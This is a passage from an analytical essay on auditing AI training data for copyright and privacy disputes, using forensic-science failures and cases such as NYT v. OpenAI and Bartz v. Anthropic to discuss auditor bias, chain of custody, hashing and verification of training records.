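An auditor could defend almost any of these choices on its own. Past cases may also influence the choices. *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison* describes an experiment in which trainees and novices wrongly declared more matches when 90 per cent of the pairs they saw were true matches than when half were. An auditor whose clients have usually been right may similarly become too ready to conclude that training occurred.

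Repeated testing is the most predictable problem. Running 20 independent tests on one innocent developer's model, each with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, gives the same 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm as testing 20 unrelated models (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). An examiner can easily reach 20 tests, since five comparison sets, two scores and two ways of cleaning the text give 20 combinations. Such tests overlap, so the true chance would be below 64 per cent, but it could still be far above 5 per cent.

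Stopping early also makes false alarms more likely. If the auditor checks the result after every 200 of the 2,000 articles and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19 per cent.

An auditor who leans towards the developer can make an adverse finding less likely by running several tests and requiring all of them to be positive, and could describe this as caution. If the developer did use the archive and each of five independent tests has an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, all five will do so only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

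### The O'Reilly study

The AI Disclosures Project's study of O'Reilly books and OpenAI's models is an example of an audit by an interested party. Tim O'Reilly, one of the three researchers, is chief executive of O'Reilly Media and worked on the research design. The O'Reilly Foundation provided part of the funding. Rosenblat and colleagues disclose these ties, which are a good reason to examine the design closely but don't establish whether the result is right.

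In the basic test, the researchers presented each paragraph and its paraphrases in all 24 possible orders, so that a preference for answer A would cancel out. Guessing would pick the original 25 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o picked it 78 per cent of the time even in books published after its training data ended. The finding therefore depends on the difference in results between 19 older books and only five newer ones.

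The researchers scored that difference in six ways and published all the results, which ranged from 0.64 to 0.84 for GPT-4o on paywalled text. Their headline figure of 0.82 is near the top of that range. One way of reaching 0.84 involved choosing the best threshold after seeing the data, which also raised GPT-4o Mini's score from 0.56 to 0.66, so they were right not to lead with it.

They also shuffled the labels "older" and "newer" among the books 5,000 times, and 1.4 per cent of the shuffles scored at least 0.82. Since they tested three models, a simple correction multiplies that by three, giving about 4 per cent. Correcting for all nine combinations of model and type of text they tried gives about 13 per cent, though this is too harsh because the combinations overlap.

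Rosenblat and colleagues tested other explanations for their result. If gradual changes in language had caused it, dividing the books at an earlier date should have worked about as well, but earlier dates gave paragraph-level scores of 0.53 to 0.58, compared with 0.635 for the real cut-off. To check whether the style of the paraphrases was responsible, they repeated part of the test with paraphrases from two other models, and GPT-4o's score went up.

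Some dates after the real cut-off scored higher than the real one, so the researchers checked the five newer books. Two had been partly available before the cut-off through the publisher's early-release programme. Removing one of them, *Building Green Software*, would have raised GPT-4o's score on all the text from 0.79 to 0.86. The researchers rightly kept both books in the headline figure, because dropping inconvenient data after seeing the results is how bias usually gets in. But that leaves only three newer books that GPT-4o could not have seen before the cut-off.

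One check went against the publisher's interest. GPT-4o had seemed to recognise paywalled text better than the free previews (0.82 against 0.64), which would have helped show that somebody got past the paywall. The advantage disappeared when the researchers compared passages just before and just after the end of the free preview, and they now call the contrast merely suggestive. In the same check, GPT-4o Mini scored 0.79 on the free passages. That may be noise, but the argument that the books' age doesn't explain the results depends partly on this model showing little sign of recognition.

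The most questionable choice was to leave two more books from 2024 out of every score. The researchers had set them aside to calibrate the test, but found that it needed no calibration. Including them would have increased the newer group from five books to seven, and the researchers do not report what the score would have been. An analysis plan registered in advance would have removed doubts about whether the omission helped the result, but they do not mention one.

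### Four remedies

The first remedy is to hide which documents are in dispute. Fingerprint researchers have tested an evidence line-up, or filler-control method. According to *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, the examiner compares the crime-scene print with the suspect's print and at least one "filler" that is known not to match. In two experiments reported in *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias*, the line-up reduced the effect of suggestive information and protected innocent suspects from false matches.

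A regulator could give the auditor six archives labelled A to F, made up of the publisher's and five that the developer cannot have used. An auditor who guessed at random would pick the publisher's one time in six. If the auditor flags three archives, the method does not work on this kind of text. However, an auditor would probably recognise a well-known newspaper, and five suitable unused archives would be hard to find. A clinic's letters would be easier to disguise once somebody had removed the names.

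Revealing the facts of the case in stages takes fewer resources. Krane and other scientists proposed this for DNA under the name sequential unmasking, in which analysts interpret the evidence and write down their conclusions before they look at the suspect's profile. The Inspector General recommended a similar rule for fingerprints after the Mayfield case. An auditor could choose the comparison set before running anything through the model, and read the server logs only after recording the result. The auditor would still need some facts from the start, such as the model's training data cutoff.

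Registration deals with more of the decisions in the table than the other remedies do. Before querying the model, the auditor sends the regulator a plan that fixes the documents, comparison set, test, threshold, prompts and stopping rule. The auditor can still depart from the plan but must say so. This would expose a threshold change like the one from 0.05 to 0.1 that Zarzecki and colleagues disclosed voluntarily.

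Registration has two weaknesses. An auditor who registers a bad comparison set will get a wrong answer even after following the procedure correctly. An auditor can also test a public chatbot privately, see which tests work, and then register those. The developer's logs might reveal the earlier queries. When the European Commission runs its own evaluations, however, it can require the developer to disable logging that would track them, so the Commission's experts would need to keep a complete record themselves.

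The fourth remedy is to have a second team repeat the work. That team should receive the articles and the question but not the first team's answer. It should also choose its own comparison set and write its own code, or it may repeat the first team's mistakes. The FBI's procedure shows that keeping the first answer secret takes some planning. If second examiners check only identifications, they can guess what the first examiner decided. A regulator should therefore send out some negative findings for checking as well.

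### Independence from whom?

Article 3 of Regulation 2026/1755 sets out how the European Commission must assess the independence of the experts it appoints to evaluate a model. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with an AI provider, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. Contracts with the provider's competitors count too. The expert must declare any interests and remain independent throughout the appointment, which the Commission can end if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence.

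These rules target bias towards the developer, which is a real risk because AI companies can offer experts well-paid work, and an expert who hopes for a contract next year has a reason to be lenient now. The Regulation does not mention hopes of future work. Because the Commission need only look back 12 months, it may also miss a contract that ended two years ago.

The factors listed in Article 3 do not include ties to the accuser, so someone who had spent years working for newspaper publishers could satisfy all of them, though the declaration of interests might reveal the connection. The provider can object to an expert only for failing the AI Act's criteria. One of those criteria is the ability to work objectively, so an objection to a publisher's consultant might succeed. But to end an appointment because of such an objection, the Commission needs observations that "manifestly and unequivocally"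 prove the failure, which is hard to prove when it concerns someone's state of mind. The article gives a publisher or a clinic's patients no corresponding right to object to an expert who is close to the developer.

Excluding everyone with a connection to either side would leave few people who understand these models. The Commission could instead ask experts about ties to complainants as well as providers, and require every expert it appoints to register a plan.

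## Chain of custody for a model that can change

An unbiased auditor with a well-tested method can still reach a wrong conclusion by testing the wrong thing. Police reduce this risk by keeping a chain of custody, a record of what they collected, who handled it and when. An officer who finds a knife seals it in a numbered bag, and everyone who takes the bag afterwards signs for it. The signatures should let other people check, without relying on the officer's memory, that the knife in court is the one from the crime scene (its identity) and that nobody altered it on the way (its integrity).

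### Correct analysis of a contaminated sample

Between 1993 and 2009, police in Germany, Austria and France found the same unknown woman's DNA at about 40 crime scenes. The crimes ranged from restaurant break-ins to the fatal shooting of a policewoman in Heilbronn, but nobody ever saw the woman. According to DW's *Shadow of a Killer* (2009), police offered €300,000 for information leading to her arrest. Investigators then found her DNA in the file of a missing man, but a new sample from his fingerprint card did not contain it.

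The DNA came from an innocent woman at a packaging company that helped produce the cotton swabs police used to collect evidence, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *‘Phantom killer’ was actually DNA mix-up*. The laboratories had identified her DNA correctly every time. PTB's *16 Years of Following False Clues*, from Germany's national measurement institute, reports that the mix-up took up nearly 20,000 working hours and cost about €25 million. It blames the police for choosing swabs unsuitable for DNA analysis. The manufacturer said the packaging expressly ruled out use at crime scenes, according to The Local's *‘Phantom killer’ cotton swabs were not made for crime scenes*.

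The forty matching results in the Heilbronn case all shared one source of error, although they had looked like strong corroboration. Police had been investigating contamination since April 2008, but tests on hundreds of unused swabs had found none. A clean control from one batch therefore did not show that other batches were clean. ISO (2016), the international standards body, later set requirements for making swabs and other products for forensic DNA work. SelectScience's *Preventing DNA Contamination* names the Heilbronn case as an important reason for that standard.

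Adam Scott spent more than four months in custody in England because a forensic laboratory reused a plastic tray. In October 2011 the laboratory, run by LGC Forensics, extracted DNA from his saliva after a spitting incident in Exeter. Within days it processed swabs from a woman who had been raped in Manchester. Andrew Rennison, then the government's Forensic Science Regulator, found that a technician had put used trays back into the extraction robot, and that traces of Scott's saliva had got into one of the woman's samples (Rennison, 2012, *Report into the circumstances of a complaint*).

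The laboratory estimated the chance of a match with somebody unrelated to Scott at one in a billion, and the police charged him on the DNA match alone. The estimate covered only the chance of a coincidental match. Scott's DNA was in the tube, so even a perfect estimate could not have revealed the mistake.

The laboratory had a warning when a blank sample in the same batch, which should have contained no DNA, gave a "strong profile", but staff attributed it to something like a single contaminated tube. Phone records later placed Scott's phone in Plymouth a few hours after the rape, and the detective in charge pressed for more tests. The first retest used the same contaminated extract and found his DNA again. When the laboratory went back to the original swabs, it did not find his DNA.

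The robot's automatic records then showed that Scott's sample and the woman's had occupied the same position in a tray. The technicians had kept no such records, so nobody could establish who had reused the tray. Accreditors had approved the extraction process after a validation study, which Rennison thought, with hindsight, could have identified the risk.

A second audit team could repeat the laboratory's mistake by recalculating scores from the first team's saved outputs. If a faulty program had inserted the publisher's articles into the prompts, the recalculated scores would contain the same error. To detect such an error, the second team needs to query the model again.

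### Yvonne Woods and the deleted data

In Colorado, the main failure was in the records. Yvonne "Missy" Woods analysed DNA for the Colorado Bureau of Investigation for 29 years and was known for finishing cases quickly. In July 2018 a colleague reviewed her work on a 1984 triple murder and found signs of contamination, according to a news feature carried by ArcaMax. Woods had deleted the data that showed it, which removed the need for more tests. According to the bureau's internal affairs report (Hassenstab, 2024, *Report of Investigation*), the reviewer caught this by taking data directly from the DNA instrument and comparing them with Woods's worksheet.

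Managers took Woods off casework, but she was back by November. The problem resurfaced in September 2023, when an intern on a research project noticed that one of her old worksheets included a measurement but not the quantity the instrument always produces with it. Investigators had identified 652 affected cases by January 2024. The bureau's count has since reached 1,045, roughly one in ten of her cases, according to Colorado Politics' *Disgraced ex CBI analyst Missy Woods sentenced to prison in DNA scandal* (2026).

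Forensic Magazine's *CBI* reports that the bureau did not find that Woods had falsified any matches, and her lawyer told CNN (2024) that she had never reported a false match. Even if that is true, missing data make her correct results hard to defend. Michael Clark received a life sentence for murder in 2012, largely because Woods had linked his DNA to a lip balm container from the scene. An independent laboratory later "statistically excluded" him, according to Colorado Politics' *Judge* (2026). A court vacated his conviction in 2025, and he is awaiting a retrial. The bureau does not count his case among the tainted ones, so its total may be too low.

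Missy Woods, a former Colorado Bureau of Investigation lab analyst, pleaded guilty in June 2026 to cybercrime, perjury, forgery and attempting to influence a public servant (First Judicial District Attorney's Office, *Former CBI Lab Analyst Missy Woods Pleads Guilty*, 2026). A judge sentenced her to ten years in prison on 8 September. The response to her conduct could cost the state more than $11 million, according to ABC News' *Former Colorado crime analyst gets 10-year prison sentence for manipulating DNA data* (2026).

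In August a judge dismissed child sexual assault charges against another man, partly because the bureau had let her conduct continue. Prosecutors have appealed, arguing that she altered nothing in that case. In September, Vaccarelli (2026) reported in *Colorado Bureau of Investigation director says department missed signs* that the bureau's director had acknowledged missing the signs for years. The American Civil Liberties Union now alleges a cover-up and wants the state's Supreme Court to act, according to CBS News' *ACLU alleges years-long cover-up in Colorado DNA scandal*.

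### What is the exhibit?

A knife sealed in an evidence bag stays the same, but a developer can change any part of an AI product without changing its name. The newspaper publisher's auditor has only that name, an account and some text on a screen. The claim about training concerns the model's weights, which the auditor can test only through a product that combines them with other software.

The most important change is to the weights. A developer may replace them overnight or give some customers a new version before others. In a letter to a New York court, OpenAI (2025) said that its last model trained on books from the pirate library LibGen was GPT-3.5, which it released in 2022 and had removed from ChatGPT by early 2023. If so, an auditor who looked for those books in a later version of ChatGPT would be testing the wrong model.

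Other changes affect the answers without changing the weights. Developers usually place hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's question, which might tell the chatbot not to recite published articles. A separate filter might block any answer that closely matches a known text. If the developer adds one after the publisher complains, the passage will disappear from the chatbot's answers even though the model still has it memorised. Changes can also make the chatbot produce text that was never in the training data, for example when web search fetches the article or a memory feature retrieves something the user pasted in last week.

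A chatbot may answer the same prompt differently even if the model hasn't changed. It normally chooses each token partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model gives. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of reciting a passage in response to an auditor's prompt, a developer who tries the prompt once has a 99 per cent chance of failing to reproduce the result. Some developers let customers turn this randomness off, but small rounding differences between computers can still change a token, and every later token may then change too.

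A screenshot settles almost none of these questions. Anyone can edit the text of a web page in a browser before capturing it. Even a genuine screenshot may leave out an earlier message in which the user pasted the whole article, and it rarely shows the exact model version, the hidden instructions or any failed attempts. A regulator can treat a screenshot as a reason to request the underlying record, but not as a substitute for it.

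### How a hash works

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. A common method, SHA-256, turns any file, from a short article to several hundred gigabytes of weights, into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, but the slightest change gives a completely different one. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" it begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same SHA-256 code.

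The publisher's auditor could send the regulator a hash of each of the 2,000 articles before testing begins, without sending the articles. If the developer later suggests that the publisher edited its archive to match the chatbot's output, the regulator can ask for the articles, recalculate the hashes and see whether anything has changed. Hashes are no use for finding copies in training data, though, because an extra space would prevent a match.

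A hash also does not show that a file was accurate when it was hashed. Woods could have deleted her data and then hashed the worksheet. The auditor should therefore hash the raw outputs as they arrive and immediately send the hashes to someone else, because anyone who controls both a file and its hash can replace both. Under Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission requires a qualified electronic signature on documents that people send it digitally. The signature identifies the signer and reveals later changes but, like a hash, does not show what happened before the signing.

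Tamim and Khan followed good practice when they tested watermark detectors. They hashed their files at every stage, archived the results and ran each experiment twice with the same seed, the starting number for the computer's random choices. Both runs produced identical files. Tamim and Khan rightly treated this as proof that the procedure was reproducible, not as additional evidence about the detectors. They could repeat their work exactly because they ran open models themselves, which a customer of a commercial chatbot cannot do.

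### What the custody record should contain

| Item | What the auditor records | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, its release date and the time of every query | Did the developer change the model? |
| Account and settings | The type of account, web search, memory, custom instructions and randomness | Could the text have come from a search or an earlier conversation? |
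| Prompts and outputs | The complete text sent and received, in its original files | Did the prompt contain the answer? |
| Failed attempts | Every refusal, error and unsuccessful prompt | How often does the result occur? |
| Disputed texts | A hash of each article, made before testing | Did the publisher alter its archive? |
| Weights | A hash, if the auditor or regulator has access to them | Is a later copy the same model? |
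| Analysis code | The programs, their versions and the random seeds | Can somebody else recalculate the scores? |
| Earlier exposure | Every occasion on which the publisher or auditor sent the articles to the developer | Did the accuser supply the text? |

Suppose the auditor tries 400 times to extract the report on a parish council, with web search and memory off, and gets a long verbatim passage four times. (These figures are invented.) The developer tries the prompt 20 times, gets nothing and accuses the auditor of making the passage up. With the full record, the regulator can see that these 20 failures are weak evidence for the accusation. If the true success rate is 1 per cent, 20 attempts will all fail about 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82).

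The regulator could ask the developer to make 400 attempts instead. If the success rate is still 1 per cent, the chance that all of them fail is only about 2 per cent. If they all failed, it would suggest that something had changed, that the auditor had been unusually lucky or that the record was wrong. To find out which, the regulator would need the version of the model that the auditor used. As soon as the regulator receives a credible report, it should tell the developer to preserve that version, with its system prompt and filters.

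An auditor who cannot see the weights cannot hash them, but can ask the developer for a hash and keep it on file. The auditor can also send the same unrelated prompts at the beginning and end of the audit and compare the token probabilities. A large shift would show that something changed during the audit. Similar probabilities would be reassuring but would not prove that the model was identical, because a change might affect only the model's handling of news articles.

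### Did the auditor supply the text?

Some developers train new models on their customers' conversations. If the auditor pastes 2,000 articles into a chatbot this year, next year's model may have learned from them, and a new test could give a positive result that the audit caused. The publisher's journalists may already have exposed their stories to training in the same way by asking a chatbot to shorten them. This could decide the clinic's case, because a doctor who used a chatbot to summarise patients' letters may have given them to the developer.

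The best protection against a model learning from the auditor's queries is to test a fixed version that the developer released before the first query, because a model cannot have learned from a query sent after its training ended. For models released after that, the auditor would have to rely on account settings that exclude conversations from training, and on the developer having respected them.

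The publisher should also log everything its staff and auditors send to AI companies. ISHI News' *ISO 18385* explains that manufacturers of forensic swabs similarly keep an elimination database of their staff's DNA, which laboratories can search when they suspect contamination.

To rank the published canary among 1,000 candidate strings, the auditor has to run the other 999 through the model as well. If the developer trains its next model on those queries, that model may learn all 1,000 strings, and the published one will no longer stand out. Repeatedly checking only the published canary could do more damage, because the next model might learn that string alone, which would lead to a false accusation.

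The auditor should also include a control like the blank sample in Scott's case, such as a few articles that the publisher has written but never released. If the chatbot recites one of them, the text must have come from the prompt, a leak or an earlier conversation, and the auditor should stop until the cause is clear. The laboratory staff in Scott's case continued despite a similar warning.

### The lost searches in New York Times v. OpenAI

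A complete record is little help if the other side can erase it. In the New York Times's lawsuit, OpenAI provided two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) so that lawyers for the Times and the Daily News could search its training data for the newspapers' articles. The lawyers and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since 1 November 2024, according to *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit*.

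On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased "all of News Plaintiffs' programs and search result data" from one machine, according to a letter from the newspapers' lawyers to the court, quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original folder structure and file names. The lawyers wrote that they had no reason to believe the erasure was intentional. *NYT To OpenAI* (Karpan, 2024) reported that the lawyers said a week's worth of results had been lost.

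OpenAI disputed this account in a reply on 22 November. It said the newspapers had requested the configuration change that caused the problem, and that the drive was only meant to be a temporary cache. The two sides also disagreed about whether OpenAI had deleted the data or merely reformatted them, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (2024).

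The dispute was about search results, not the training data, so the newspapers could rerun the searches. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* reports that this meant repeating weeks of work at considerable expense. Whoever was responsible, the newspapers had left important results on a machine their opponent controlled, apparently without a complete copy elsewhere.

A regulator that searches a developer's data should have a neutral party back up the results every day. If confidentiality rules prevent this, the searchers could at least take away hashes of the files, which reveal almost nothing about the contents. Hashes would show whether recovered files were intact but could not restore lost ones.

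### When the Commission turns off the developer's logs

Courts may treat a developer's logs as evidence worth protecting. In May 2025 the magistrate judge in the same litigation, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.*, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if users or privacy laws required their deletion (Wang, 2025). OpenAI's duty to keep new logs under the order ended that September.

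When the European Commission conducts its own evaluation of a model, Article 2(3) of Regulation 2026/1755 allows it to require the developer to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access to the model, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

This power is justified because a developer that could read the Commission's prompts would know which articles were in dispute, and could add a filter or adjust the model before the evaluation ended. The prompts might also contain a clinic's letters, which the developer should not receive again. Article 2 also allows the Commission to request access to inspect and modify the system's state while it is interacting with the model. This access could let the Commission's experts see the hidden instructions and turn off web search, which the publisher's auditor may be unable to do.

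The disadvantage is that the Commission may then have the only record. In both the Scott and Woods cases, the truth came out because a machine had kept data that nobody had edited. A developer without logs has no such data to check the Commission's account against. If the Commission's experts ran 300 prompts and reported only the five that worked, the developer could not find the other 295 in its own files.

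The Regulation does not require the Commission to log its queries. Even the outside lawyers and experts who inspect the file for the developer have no right to see the Commission's internal documents, and the Regulation leaves open whether these would include a log of unsuccessful prompts. The Commission could remove the doubt by promising, in its decision requesting access, to put the complete log on the file.

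The Commission could also send the developer a hash of each day's log during the evaluation. The hash would reveal nothing about the prompts, but once the developer's experts received the log, they could use the hash to check that nobody had changed it since. A hash cannot show that the original log was complete, so the developer could also count the Commission's queries without recording their text, which would hardly threaten the confidentiality of the test. If the developer counted 12,000 queries and the Commission's log contained 9,000, the developer's lawyers could ask for the missing 3,000.

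## Training records as evidence

Even a perfect log of the auditor's queries shows only how the chatbot answered, so the regulator still has to infer what the developer did years earlier. The developer may have recorded this in logs of what its programs downloaded, lists of the datasets in each training run, the code that filtered those datasets, and messages in which engineers discussed the work.

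These records can settle whether the developer trained the model on the publisher's article, which tests on the model can only make more or less probable. Dataset inference, for example, had a likelihood ratio of only about 3.3 in Zarzecki and colleagues' evaluations. If the regulator finds the article in a dataset file and a log showing that the developer trained the model on that file, it has almost nothing left to infer. But most records cover only part of the path from a web page to a model.

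| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Download log | The developer copied the article from a particular address on a particular date | Whether the article was used in training |
| Dataset list | The article was in a collection that the developer held | Whether a filter later removed it |
| Filtering code | Which kinds of document the developer removed | Whether the engineers ran that version of the code |
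| Training log | Which files the model processed, and in what order | Where the files came from |
| Supplier contract | Who sold the data | Where the supplier got it |
| Internal messages | What the staff knew and planned | Whether they carried out the plan |

Unlike any test on the model, the download log could show whether the developer got past the publisher's paywall or found the article on another site.

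Filtering code matters because a description of a program can omit some of what the program does. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, by Cen, Ismael and Zheng, describes a source code audit of the DNA software FST. The audit found that FST ignored some of the less informative loci, which nobody could have learned from its published method. The omission could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty. Similarly, a developer may have a policy of removing paywalled articles but use a filter that misses most of them.

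### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in August 2024. Their case relied on the company's own files. According to the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, a co-founder downloaded Books3, a pirated collection of 196,640 books, in early 2021 and at least five million more files from the pirate library LibGen that June. The company added at least two million from another pirate library, PiLiMi, in July 2022. The chief executive had written about wanting to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". Later messages described the company as "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books, for legal reasons, but the company kept the books.

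Judge William Alsup did not have to analyse how the models behaved. The authors who sued did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books, and he assumed, as they claimed, that the models had memorised the books. He ruled that training on the books was fair use, which US copyright law permits, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not.

The downloads mattered most under the ruling, and the evidence about them was excellent, but the evidence about training was thinner. Anthropic had given the authors a spreadsheet of what went into the data for various models, then took it back, and the two sides were still disputing it when Alsup ruled. He could still find that Anthropic had used at least one work by each author at every stage, from the library to a trained model. A publisher that needs to prove training, rather than copying, would want the spreadsheet.

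Anthropic then argued that nobody could reliably say which books were in the millions of files. The same court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) explains why Alsup disagreed. Anthropic had also downloaded the pirate libraries' catalogues, which gave an ISBN (the standard number for a published book) for many files and a hash for checking that a file was the one listed. An employee swore that the company had "never relied on this metadata to identify specific books". But when the LibGen catalogue arrived, the co-founder had told colleagues which columns held the ISBNs and hashes. Messages written at the time are often better evidence than statements prepared for a lawsuit, although a jury might have accepted both.

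The catalogues contained errors. Anthropic's expert found that users had posted 13,733 complaints about LibGen over several years, or about one for every 400 books. Alsup took this to suggest an error rate below 1 per cent. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) applies the one-in-400 rate to all seven million files and estimates that about 17,500 books were misidentified. Neither figure measures errors directly, because users may not report every mistake and a complaint may concern something minor. When the expert declined to estimate whether errors exceeded 1 per cent, Alsup counted the missing estimate against Anthropic, which had all the information. He also excluded Books3 from the class action because its records were too sparse to identify titles and authors reliably.

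Publishers Weekly (2025) reported that Alsup gave Anthropic until 1 August to hand over the titles, authors, publishers and ISBNs of the pirated books. The two sides settled that month, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Anthropic pays $1.5 billion for 482,460 listed works, or about $3,000 each. The list is much shorter than seven million partly because it counts each work once and leaves out books without a timely US copyright registration. No jury tested the evidence, and the court noted that the authors might have lost at trial.

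### What developers must publish

The publisher in the running example has no lawsuit and would start with whatever the developer has made public. The AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The European Commission's notice on the summary quotes an introductory passage of the Act, which says the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", to protect trade secrets. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary should help copyright holders and others exercise their rights.

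The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that developers must list the websites from which they took the most data. The Commission's template sets the cut-off for larger companies at the top 10 per cent of domains by volume. If the newspaper's domain is on the list, the publisher knows that the developer collected pages from its site, but not whether those pages included any of the 2,000 paywalled articles. If the domain is missing, the site may have fallen below the cut-off, or the articles may have come from a dataset that someone else compiled.

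California's AB 2013 has required similar summaries since 1 January 2026. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists what the law covers, including the sources of the data, the number of data points, and whether the developer bought or licensed any of the data. Developers must also state whether the data include copyrighted or personal information. Almost any large developer would have to answer yes, so the clinic's patients would learn nothing about their letters from that answer. The law sets no penalty of its own. xAI sued to block it, but in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case went ahead.

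Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for this mismatch between what a law is for and what it makes companies disclose. They describe a more useful form of disclosure, membership access, in which someone submits a document and the developer says whether it was in the data. This would suit both the publisher and the clinic, and the developer would not have to reveal the rest of its dataset. The developer would still have to decide how close a match counts, and the person asking would have to trust the answer.

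In October 2026, over 150 book publishers urged the EU to make developers disclose which works they train on, according to The Village Україна's *Понад 150 видавців вимагають від ЄС зобов'язати розробників ШІ розкривати дані* (2026). This is more information than the present summaries provide.

### The information requests of August 2026

The AI Office can demand much more information than the public sees. The European Commission explains that providers must give the office their technical documentation on request. The documentation must cover where the data came from and how the provider selected and filtered it, but it need not list every document. The Commission can then ask for further records under the procedure in Regulation 2026/1755. Data protection authorities can separately order a company to hand over information, and could do so in the clinic's case.

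The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. In some, the Office asked leading developers about security, such as how they would prevent model theft.

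The European Commission asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission chose developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores the request may receive a second one, and can then be fined for not replying.

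These requests were about compliance in general. A developer could describe its copyright policy at length without revealing whether it had used a particular newspaper. To find out, the AI Office would have to ask about the newspaper by name, and someone would have to give it a reason to ask. The publisher could submit its audit through the office's complaints channel, and an engineer who remembers the download could use its whistleblower channel.

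Private claimants have a harder time obtaining evidence. Cen and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" in which a court will not order a company to disclose evidence until the claimant shows why it is needed, and the claimant cannot show this without the evidence. The publisher's audit might be enough to persuade a court to order disclosure even if it is too weak to prove the claim.

### Gaps in the records

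Some records no longer exist. OpenAI has told the New York court that in 2022 it deleted two datasets of books taken from LibGen because it had stopped using them. The authors suing the company doubt that explanation and have sought the internal messages about the deletion. Nobody can now search those copies for a particular book. Organisations also delete files routinely. Cen and colleagues cite a Canadian immigration case in which officials used spreadsheets to process visa applications and deleted them every day.

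Other records were never complete. An engineer may have downloaded a dataset for an experiment without noting its source, and a later team may have used it in a commercial model. If the developer bought the data, its records may contain only an invoice and a vague label such as "medical dialogue, English". The clinic's letters could have reached that dataset through a transcription company and a data broker, and the regulator would have to follow the contracts back to the clinic.

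The most serious weakness is that the accused party keeps the records. A dishonest developer could remove the publisher's articles from the copy of the dataset it shows the regulator, and a careless one could search the wrong version and truthfully report finding nothing. The regulator therefore needs a way to check that the records describe the model on sale.

### Checking the records against the model

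Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed such a check, which they called a proof of training data, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). During training, the developer periodically saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. It later gives them to a verifier, along with the training code and the data in the order the model processed them. It must also commit to the random seed in advance, so that it cannot search afterwards for one that makes a false record fit.

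The verifier can start from one checkpoint, train on the data the developer says came next, and check whether the result is close to the following checkpoint. Repeating the whole run would take far too much computation, so the verifier repeats only some stretches. Another test needs less computation and relies on the fact that a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. If the developer used a block of text between two checkpoints, the model's predictions of that text should improve noticeably between them. Researchers tried this on small language models and caught many kinds of false record.

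Omissions are harder to catch than false entries. Shen and colleagues distinguish between checking that the developer used the data it disclosed and checking that it disclosed all the data it used. The second is very difficult for a verifier who does not know what might be missing. Suppose a developer divides its training run into 1,000 stretches and leaves the publisher's articles out of the record for one of them. A verifier who repeats ten stretches at random has a 1 per cent chance of picking that one. Even if it does, 2,000 articles might change the weights too little to stand out from ordinary rounding differences between computers.

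But the regulator knows what might be missing, because the publisher has supplied the articles. It can measure how well each checkpoint predicts them and look for a sudden improvement. Each checkpoint would serve as a reference model for the next one. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 87 pairs of documents were enough to detect a collection using a reference model from before the last stage of training, and checkpoints closer together should need fewer pairs. The regulator would still need suitable comparison articles.

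Later research has made the checks more exact but not yet practical for the largest models. In 2024 Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed how to control the rounding differences so that a second party using different hardware could repeat a training run and get identical weights. They tested the method on models with up to about 117 million weights. Another group's system, Kaizen, can prove mathematically that a model was trained on a particular dataset, without revealing the data. For an image model with 10 million weights, each training step took about 15 minutes to prove. Commercial language models have thousands of times as many weights and are trained over a huge number of steps.

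Neither method shows where the data came from. A developer could rewrite the publisher's articles, train on the rewritten versions and prove that the model learned from exactly those files.

The regulator can also run a simple check with existing technology by getting the chatbot to recite long passages from many sources and searching the disclosed dataset for them. If the dataset contains neither a passage nor anything close to it, the dataset is probably incomplete. If the regulator finds all of 50 such passages, the 3/n rule implies that up to about 6 per cent of the texts the model can recite could still be missing. The check provides little evidence about texts that the model processed but cannot recite, which may include most of the publisher's archive. The regulator can check for some of those by comparing the download logs with the newspaper's server logs.

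### Should missing records count against the developer?

If the developer has no records, a regulator could draw an adverse inference, which means treating their absence as evidence that the developer used the disputed articles. A presumption goes further, because the decision-maker must accept the claim unless the developer disproves it. In December 2025, French senators introduced a bill that would create a presumption that an AI provider had used a protected work if something about the system's development or output made this plausible.

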